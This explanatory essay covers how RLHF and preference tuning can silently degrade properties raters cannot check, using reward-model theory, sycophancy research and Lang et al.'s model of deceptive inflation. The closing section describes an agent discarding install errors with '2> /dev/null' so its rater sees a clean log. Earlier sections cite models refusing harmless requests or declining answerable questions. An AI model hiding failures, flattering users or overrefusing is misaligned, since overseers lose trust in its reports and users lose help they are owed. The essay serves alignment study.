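# When optimizing for rater approval erodes properties raters cannot see

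## How rater approval becomes a training target, and what raters cannot see

A large language model's first and longest training teaches it to predict the next word in documents, mostly from the web. This makes it able to continue text, but a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one model at this stage continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then went on to Florida politics, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training, which includes preference tuning. In preference tuning, raters judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they like more likely. Raters are people, or models that stand in for people, and rater approval is their verdict, whether a vote or a score.

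Raters can tell whether an answer is clear, polite and to the point, but they often cannot tell whether code is secure or a confident claim is true. An unseen property is a feature of an answer that matters but that raters cannot check under the conditions of rating. Training for approval may cause a silent regression, in which an unseen property weakens while approval holds steady or rises.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about sumatriptan, a common migraine drug. The answer explains in warm, orderly prose how the drug works, when to take it and which side effects to expect. But it omits a contraindication, which is a condition that rules out a treatment. People with coronary heart disease should not take sumatriptan because it can narrow the arteries of the heart. A reader without medical training would still think the answer was very good.

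### From a vote to a reward

The standard method for training a model on rater approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is older than chatbots, but most developers started from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI researchers collected human comparisons of model outputs and used them as the reward signal for GPT-3. Before raters compare any outputs, the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating examples, which produces the starting model for RLHF.

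The starting model then writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks one. For example, answer A might be the sumatriptan text above, and answer B the same text plus a paragraph about heart disease. The vote records only which answer the rater preferred, not why, or whether either was right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

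Votes are too slow and expensive to collect for every answer the model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to them. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the reward $r$. The link between rewards and votes is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

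The predicted vote depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' votes as probable as possible. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer A, the answer without the warning, because it is shorter and more reassuring. The best-fitting gap is then $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41, in A's favor. The reward model may well have learned the contents of the drug's leaflet during its earlier training, but fitting rewards it for using that knowledge only if this helps it predict the votes.

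In the last step the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model. It measures that distance with the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become, taken over the answers the new model writes. The distance a model moves while being trained to increase reward is a fair measure of optimization pressure, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of distance. The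 penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the raters saw. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use this penalty in 2026.

In the exact solution to this problem, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model writes sumatriptan answers A and B equally often. If $\beta$ is 1, the tuned model writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters' votes. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it writes A about 58 times for every B, so a mild preference among raters becomes a near-certainty in the model. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so whether warnings become rarer depends on how they correlate with everything else that raters reward.

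Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers that raters voted on. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF, so the votes are still the only information about which answer is better.

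Many of the preference votes now come from other models rather than people. Lambert reports that academic studies find these synthetic preferences about as useful as human ones, but that leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive asset and outsiders do not know how much of each kind they use. When a program can check an answer, for example by verifying a sum or running a test suite, developers increasingly use the result as the reward. Preference tuning is still used for a large share of the questions that no program can check, such as those asking for medical advice.

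### Three scores for one answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores that the same answer can receive: the true reward, the human reward and the training reward. The true reward is what developers want, such as correctness. The gold label is the best available verdict on it, from full tests, records or experts without a time limit. The human reward is a rater's verdict, usually given under time pressure. The training reward is the reward model's prediction of that verdict. For the sumatriptan answer, the gold label is "unsafe", the rater's verdict is "good" and the reward model's prediction is high.

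*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the gap between the reward model and the rater by replacing human raters with a fixed reward model and training other reward models on its labels. As a language model was optimized against one of these trained reward models, its score from the fixed model rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point, then stalled or fell, even as its score from the reward model it was trained on kept rising.

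In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved, for a simplified setting in which answer quality follows a bell curve, that the largest possible gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, more optimization pressure brings no further gain and risks doing harm. Collecting more comparisons raises the largest possible gain very slowly, since doubling it requires raising $M$ to the fourth power.

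Both papers call the stand-in's score "gold", which can be misread as meaning a checked fact. The stand-in in the 2026 experiments is a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so its score is much closer to a rater's opinion. The curves show a reward model diverging from its rater. More votes narrow that gap, but they don't narrow the gap between the rater and the checked facts. If raters have never heard of the heart warning, even a million of their votes would only help the reward model predict their indifference to it more accurately.

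The two gaps also differ in how easy they are to notice. When training exploits flaws in the reward model, it tends to produce output no rater would approve. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and long runs of special characters. Wen and colleagues mention an older summarization system that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap but produced barely readable summaries. A developer who reads a few samples sees the problem and can reject the model. When training exploits the raters, the samples look fine because training selected for output that looks fine to people. A developer who checks them is in the same position as the raters, so an engineer reading the sumatriptan answer would approve it too.

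Exploiting raters is harder than exploiting the reward model. The language model interacts only with the reward model during training, so a trick has to work there first and then also work on people. Wen and colleagues argue that this can happen because the reward model inherits human weaknesses from the votes. Their experiment, in which raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, is the best-known evidence for this, but it is disputed. Padding and heavy formatting are an intermediate case. They win votes, but anyone who thinks to look can measure them, and Lambert counts them among the easier biases to correct.

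Gold labels would settle most of these questions if they were easier to collect. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a safety benchmark from 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists, plus 1,000 altered versions. A panel of 29 physicians provided 12,747 ratings, three for each of the 4,249 actions a doctor might take in those cases. Even these gold labels are judgments. The experts' ratings of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, which is high agreement but leaves some cases open.

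### Why a property goes unseen

Whether a property is unseen depends on the rater and the conditions. The reasons fall into four groups, and they call for different repairs.

Raters miss some properties because they are not shown the relevant material. Suppose the chatbot looked up the sumatriptan leaflet before answering, and the heart warning was in the search result. A rater who sees the finished answer but not the tool log cannot know that the model had the warning and left it out. Raters can open cited sources, but many do not. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on chatbots with web search, found that citations supporting the claim raised approval with a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

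Other raters do better. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. Length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed Search Arena's users (0.141 against 0.33). The human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) penalized answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list, but a reader can catch that fault without opening any source. Raters on one platform can therefore notice a property that raters on another miss, so a result about one group may not hold for another.

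Raters also have limited time. A rater who could find the heart warning in twenty minutes of reading may have only three. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, while the benchmark the programs came from has about 34 tests per problem. People who test so little will usually miss a fault that only an unusual input exposes.

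More time does not help a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge. In December 2024 Google changed its instructions to contractors who rate answers from its Gemini models, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, which draws on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Until then, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a question about cardiology. The new guidance told contractors not to skip prompts that need specialized knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* adds that they were to rate the parts they understood and leave a note about the rest. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, so the episode is stronger evidence about who rates answers than about what trains the model.

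Omissions are especially hard for raters without expertise to notice. A false statement might look odd to them, but they are unlikely to miss a warning they never knew was needed. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the potentially severe errors in medical advice across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. They tested finished systems, so the figure does not show whether preference tuning caused the omissions.

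Finally, some properties cannot be judged from a single answer. One is calibration, the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. If a model says it is 90% sure and is wrong, that one answer doesn't show that it is poorly calibrated; a checker needs a few hundred such statements to see whether about nine in ten are correct. Rare failures are also easy to miss in a small sample. The best system in the NOHARM tests made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, so a flawless reviewer who read 20 of its answers would have a better than even chance of seeing no such error. Any harm to the patient with heart disease would also happen only after the rater had voted.

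Raters can miss the sumatriptan omission for all of these reasons at once, so fixing only some of them may not help much. If a hurried rater with no medical training were given the search log, the warning would be on the screen, but the rating might not change.

### Three claims to keep apart

Showing that raters cannot see a property does not show that training on their votes made it worse. The argument involves three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

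One claim is that raters miss the property, which researchers can test without training a model. They have raters and a gold-standard check judge the same answers, then count the disagreements. A common measure is the rater false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right.

Another claim is that tuning makes the property worse. This does not follow from raters being unable to see the property, because it can still improve if it is correlated with something they like. If raters favor thorough answers, and thorough answers contain more warnings, warnings become more common even if no rater chose an answer for its warnings. Lambert notes that learning from preferences alone also improves mathematics and coding. To show that tuning made the property worse, researchers need gold labels for answers from both the tuned model and the starting model.

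The third claim is that preference tuning caused the loss. A commercial model goes through several kinds of training, and its developer then adds standing instructions and safety filters, any of which could have caused the loss. In 2023, users complained that Meta's Llama 2 chat models had received "too much RLHF" because they refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert considers that diagnosis inaccurate and points instead to the guidelines behind the training data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model, one to maximize rater approval and the other to maximize the gold label, with everything else held the same. Both would then be scored with gold labels.

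Outsiders can rarely run that test on the models people use. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers who want the causal answer mostly have to train models themselves, using ones they can afford to train.

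## Theory: how selecting for approval moves a property nobody scores

Preference tuning raises or lowers the probability of whole answers, so it can also change how often their traits appear, including traits that no rater judged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how far such a trait moves and in which direction. The paper studies sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, but its main theorem applies to any trait of an answer.

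### The covariance theorem

The theorem starts from the exponential reweighting that solves the RLHF objective exactly:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

This $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty weight in the objective, so a larger $\beta$ now means more optimization pressure. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

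Let $g$ be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's rate in the tuned model is then $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtract its old rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]$, and what remains is a covariance divided by the average weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

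A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. The formula does not depend on whether raters noticed the trait or would have minded it.

If $p$ is the starting share of answers with the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it, tuning changes that share by $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$. Equivalently, tuning multiplies the odds of the trait by $m_1/m_0$.

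Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers to a question hide a flaw. Flawed answers earn reward 1 and sound ones 0, perhaps because the flaw tends to come with a more confident tone. At $\beta=1$, a flawed answer has weight $e\approx2.72$ and a sound one has weight 1. The flawed answers' combined weight is then $0.2\times2.72=0.54$, against 0.8 for the sound ones, so the share of flawed answers rises to 40%. At $\beta=2$ it reaches 65%. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 2, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.65, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

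Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r)=\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the mean rewards of answers with and without the trait. The direction then depends only on which mean is higher. For the example, this approximation gives a flawed share of 36% at $\beta=1$, somewhat below the exact 40%.

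Developers can also apply pressure without training, by drawing $N$ answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Under this best-of-$N$ selection, the change in the mean of $g$ is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. The example has many ties, but its result is easy to calculate directly. Best-of-4 returns a sound answer only if all four draws are sound, which happens with probability $0.8^4=0.41$, so it returns a flawed one 59% of the time. With 16 draws, it returns a flawed one 97% of the time.

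### When a trait stays put

If flawed and sound answers have the same distribution of rewards, $m_1$ equals $m_0$ and no amount of pressure changes the flawed share. Tuning can therefore leave a property intact even when raters cannot see it. If only the mean rewards are equal, the flawed share is guaranteed to stay steady only while pressure is weak, because the exponential weights the highest rewards more heavily as $\beta$ grows.

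Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses for this reason. In a version with the hidden flaw, every sound answer earns reward 1, while flawed answers earn 0 except for one in fifty, which earns 5. Flawed answers have a lower mean reward (0.1), and mild tuning reduces their share from 20% to 16% at $\beta=0.5$. Stronger tuning raises it to 27% at $\beta=1$ and 94% at $\beta=2$, where almost all the tuned model's answers are the rare high scorers. A trial run with only mild tuning would therefore have been misleading about the effect of stronger tuning. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with three possible answers. The better of the two common answers earns the higher reward, yet strong tuning favors the third and worst answer, which the starting model writes only 2% of the time.

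A trait also cannot change if the starting model never varies on it, since $p(1-p)$ is then zero. If a model corrects a certain misconception every time, it produces no uncorrected answers for tuning to favor. This protection is fragile because language models rarely assign an answer a probability of exactly zero. If one answer in 10,000 has the flaw and its reward advantage times $\beta$ is 10, tuning multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the flawed share rises to 69%.

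### From votes to a biased reward

The theorem takes the reward as given, but a reward model learns from votes. To trace the bias back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each such pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and they call the average $B$:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

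Their Theorem 4 covers votes that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Its proof shows that, with unlimited votes and a flexible enough reward model, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals $B$. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time on every mixed pair, the gap is 0.41, as it was for the two sumatriptan answers, and weak tuning makes the model more sycophantic.

A majority of votes for agreement is not enough to produce this. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the mixed pairs but only 1% of the time on the rest, where the error is glaring. Agreement still wins 54% of all votes, but $B$ is about $-0.09$ because near-certain defeats have large negative log-odds. If raters occasionally catch an error and reject it almost unanimously, those rejections can outweigh a mild preference for being agreed with. If raters can't see the errors at all,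 there are no such rejections to offset that preference.

Real votes fit the formula only approximately. Theorem 5 allows for this by subtracting a margin:

$$\bar r_1-\bar r_0\;\ge\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed-pair votes, and all true and predicted vote probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, the margin is 0.22, which is smaller than the 0.41 tilt, so the tilt survives. With an average error of four points, the margin is 0.44, so the tilt may remain but is no longer guaranteed.

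Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as happens when a chatbot's users vote on its replies.

The researchers measured how often real reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions with a wrong guess or a challenge attached. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds a tentative "yes". For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that backed the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward.

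Next they applied best-of-$N$ selection to a separate model's answers. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. The original scores have a confound because the researchers had instructed the answering model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The reward models may have scored the supportive answers higher partly for the encouraging style that came with that instruction. The selection test used answers written without those instructions, and the measured gaps still predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

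The same result means that reward models can work against sycophancy on most questions and still increase it on a large minority. Which effect wins overall depends on the sizes of the gaps and on how much the starting model varies. In the one pair of public checkpoints that the researchers compared, the RLHF version was more sycophantic than its starting model. (The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase.)

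### Why approval and soundness often pull apart

A covariance can have either sign, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect harm, but an older argument from economics does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who can measure only some of what their workers do. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

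The outcome depends on how the two tasks interact in the teacher's costs. If test scores measure basic skills without error, the best bonus rate in their model is

$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the cost of further effort on higher-order thinking rises with that effort. When the tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should shrink. In the extreme case, where effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, any bonus pulls all the effort to the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage with no bonus is then the best contract.

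That conclusion assumes that people do some work without a bonus, as conscientious teachers do. Similarly, a model includes some safety warnings before preference tuning because the text it learned from did. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to skip preference tuning on questions where raters miss what matters most, and keep what the model learned by imitation.

A language model's answer has limited room. If raters prefer a 200-word answer about sumatriptan, a sentence warning about heart disease takes the place of a sentence of reassurance. Among answers of that length, the more reassuring ones therefore tend to contain fewer warnings, and tuning amplifies this unfavorable covariance.

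When $C_{12}$ is negative, work on one task instead makes the other easier, so a bonus for the measured task improves both. Medical knowledge probably has this effect, because a model that understands migraine drugs better can write both a clearer explanation and a more complete list of warnings. Under the multitask argument, losses should therefore occur mainly where good qualities compete for space or attention, and much less where they draw on the same ability.

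Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI training and reach a stronger conclusion. They prove that an optimized system underinvests in every quality its evaluation leaves out, whichever alignment method its developers use, and call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But they measure underinvestment against the best possible division of effort. A tuned model can fall short of that ideal and still be better than the model it started from, so the proof does not establish that tuning makes anything worse. They also assume that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, which rules out abilities that improve several qualities at once.

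*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the outcome of optimization with the starting point. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and an optimizer maximizes a score that counts only some of them. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could still raise its score by reducing an uncounted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a counted one.

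Hitting the minimum is not always a disaster, and a guarantee of net harm takes further conditions. One is that an uncounted attribute can fall far enough to hurt. The other, roughly, is that pushing the world far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This second condition holds if three things are true:

- The value gained per unit of resource keeps shrinking toward zero as an attribute grows.
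- Values and resource costs add up separately across attributes.
- More of an attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), whose squares can sum to at most 100. People value the sum of all four, but the score counts only the first two. With illustrative starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, and if no attribute can fall below zero, total value rises from 16 to 20 as the optimizer brings all four attributes to 5. It then falls to 14.1 as the two counted attributes reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. The score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

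Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a score helps at first if the score covers the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource and the optimizer wastes no resources. For a chatbot that can barely hold a conversation, those attributes are plausibly clarity and relevance, in which case training it on approval is a good idea for a while.

### The rise and fall of true quality

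The stand-in rater's score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had the same shape. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI fitted formulas to it in 2022. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the gain in that score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

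Under best-of-$N$, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula for this curve was chosen using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues showed that if the error is independent of true quality and both follow bell curves, true quality rises more slowly than the reward but never declines. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem establishes that as $\beta$ increases, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward among the answers the model writes at that $\beta$. True quality therefore peaks when the better answers in the model's current output no longer earn more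 reward, and it falls once the answers that earn more tend to be worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality.

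Stronger selection does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount is harmless, because it still ranks answers perfectly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, under common conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

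The KL penalty also has limits. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it works well when very large reward errors are extremely rare. When such errors are somewhat more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can earn unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. In the reward models they tested, very large errors appeared to be extremely rare.

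Better reward models also help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward largely by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-$N$ selection on school mathematics problems first improved and then got worse under several reward models, and that penalizing unfamiliar answers removed the decline. Developers can also repeatedly collect new votes and retrain the reward model, which slows overoptimization but with smaller gains each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

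Steep declines still occur. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and tested them on questions unlike those in training. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### A flat average can hide large changes

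In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that true quality leveled off instead of collapsing. They tuned small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built from the same two families, and measured true quality as the average score of two larger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality, but quality never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. The main 2022 experiments had no such penalty, and in the runs that did, it acted like stopping early, so the plateau is compatible with the earlier rise and fall.

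The average stayed level, but some properties changed greatly. The researchers asked ordinary factual questions and also asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. For these, an honest answer would be "I can't verify that."

| Model tuned | Reward model | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
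|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83% → 97% | 10% → 10% | 41% → 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 95% → 100% | 21% → 10% | 35% → 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 83% → 17% | 10% → 67% | 41% → 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 95% → 30% | 21% → 98% | 35% → 2% |

Neither reward model checked facts, but they rewarded different kinds of answers. In the starting models' answers, the Qwen reward model scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and training against it made invention nearly universal. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Models trained against it invented far less, but they also stopped answering questions they could have answered.

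Sycophancy provided the opposite test. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion earned about the same reward as those that did not, although their true quality was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Among answers that committed to one side, the effect of a wrong suggestion stayed within 0.09 of its starting level in all four pairings, though the last result is highly uncertain because few answers committed to a side. This is good evidence for the theorem's less obvious prediction, that a fault the reward ignores will persist without growing.

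A forecast based only on the starting model can be wrong. At first, the Llama reward model scored the Qwen model's inventions no higher or lower than its honest answers. The weak-pressure formula would therefore predict no change, but invention fell from 83% to 17%. By the end of training, the same reward model scored deflection higher by about half a standard deviation, so the gap arose among the kinds of answer the Qwen model learned to write during training.

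### What the idealizations leave out

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model is trained on unlimited votes and that the language model reaches the exact optimum. Neither assumption holds in practice, and departures from either can add changes unrelated to the raters' bias.

The theorem makes a less obvious simplification by treating each question separately, so that tuning on one has no effect on another. A real model uses the same parameters for every question. If raters reward a confident tone in travel advice, the model may also adopt it in medical advice, even on questions where the starting model was reliably cautious and no rater voted. In the ideal solution, tuning cannot change a trait that never varies in the starting model's answers to a question, but in a trained network it may.

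A rater who cannot see part of the work still forms a belief about it, and an AI model can influence that belief. The multitask models leave this out and treat an unmeasured quality as absent from the score. None of these theorems covers deceptive inflation, in which an AI model makes its work look better than it is.

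## Theory: what goes wrong when raters see only part of what the model did

When an AI agent searches the web or runs commands, the person rating its work usually sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation mathematically and proves which failures it can produce.

### True value and apparent value

In the model, a run is the sequence of states that an agent passes through during a task. Each state has a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the run's true value, $G$. The agent sees every state, but the rater sees only a record of the run, such as a log. Several runs can produce the same record, so the rater assigns each of them a probability and takes the weighted average of their true values as the run's apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater's votes between two runs follow the Bradley-Terry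 formula, with apparent values in place of true values.

Standard RLHF treats these votes as judgments of the runs themselves, so it learns apparent value and trains the agent to maximize it. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same votes.

The rater can be wrong in either direction:

$$E^{+}=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^{-}=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^{+}$ is the rater's overestimation error and $E^{-}$ the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use their averages to compare an agent with a reference agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than the reference agent's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, which leaves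 no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem takes the best possible agent as the reference. If RLHF selects an agent that looks better than this one but is truly worse, the selected agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For every run, $E^{+}-E^{-}=G_{\text{obs}}-G$. Averaging this over each agent's runs and comparing the two agents gives

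$$\underbrace{\Delta E^{+}}_{\text{more overestimation}}+\underbrace{(-\Delta E^{-})}_{\text{less underestimation}}=\underbrace{\Delta J_{\text{obs}}}_{\text{gain in apparent value}}+\underbrace{(-\Delta J)}_{\text{loss of true value}}$$

where $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are average true and apparent value. Both terms on the right are positive, so at least one on the left must be too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality: the rater's error must shift in the selected agent's favor by at least as much as the true value lost.

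The theorem assumes that a run fully determines its record, that votes are unlimited and that training finds the exact optimum. Its most important assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent's behavior changes. Lang and colleagues show that if a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, apparent value would equal true value on average, however little of each run the rater saw.

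### An installation with hidden errors

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success is worth another 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add `2> /dev/null` to the install command, which discards any error messages. Users dislike hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra $r$ points.

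After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, as if the agent had stopped there. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing this log. With $r=1$, the run is worth $1-6=-5$ if it hid a failure and $1$ if the agent stopped, so its apparent value is $1-6p_H$. At $p_H=0.5$, this is $-2$. A visible failure gets $-4$, so hiding the failure raises the run's apparent value by 2 points but lowers its true value by 1 point.

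The table gives the average value of each plan in two settings.

| Plan after the driver | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time, $p_H=0.5$) | Apparent value | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time, $p_H=0.9$) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA and discard errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

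In the first setting, normal logging is best, but RLHF selects the plan that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation. Compared with normal logging, that plan's true value is 0.5 lower and its apparent value is 1 higher, which together account for an overestimation error of 1.5. Hiding errors raises apparent value as long as $p_H$ is below $5/(5+r)$, or 83% here. If the rater learned that this agent hides every failure, $p_H$ would rise to 1 and hiding errors would no longer raise apparent value.

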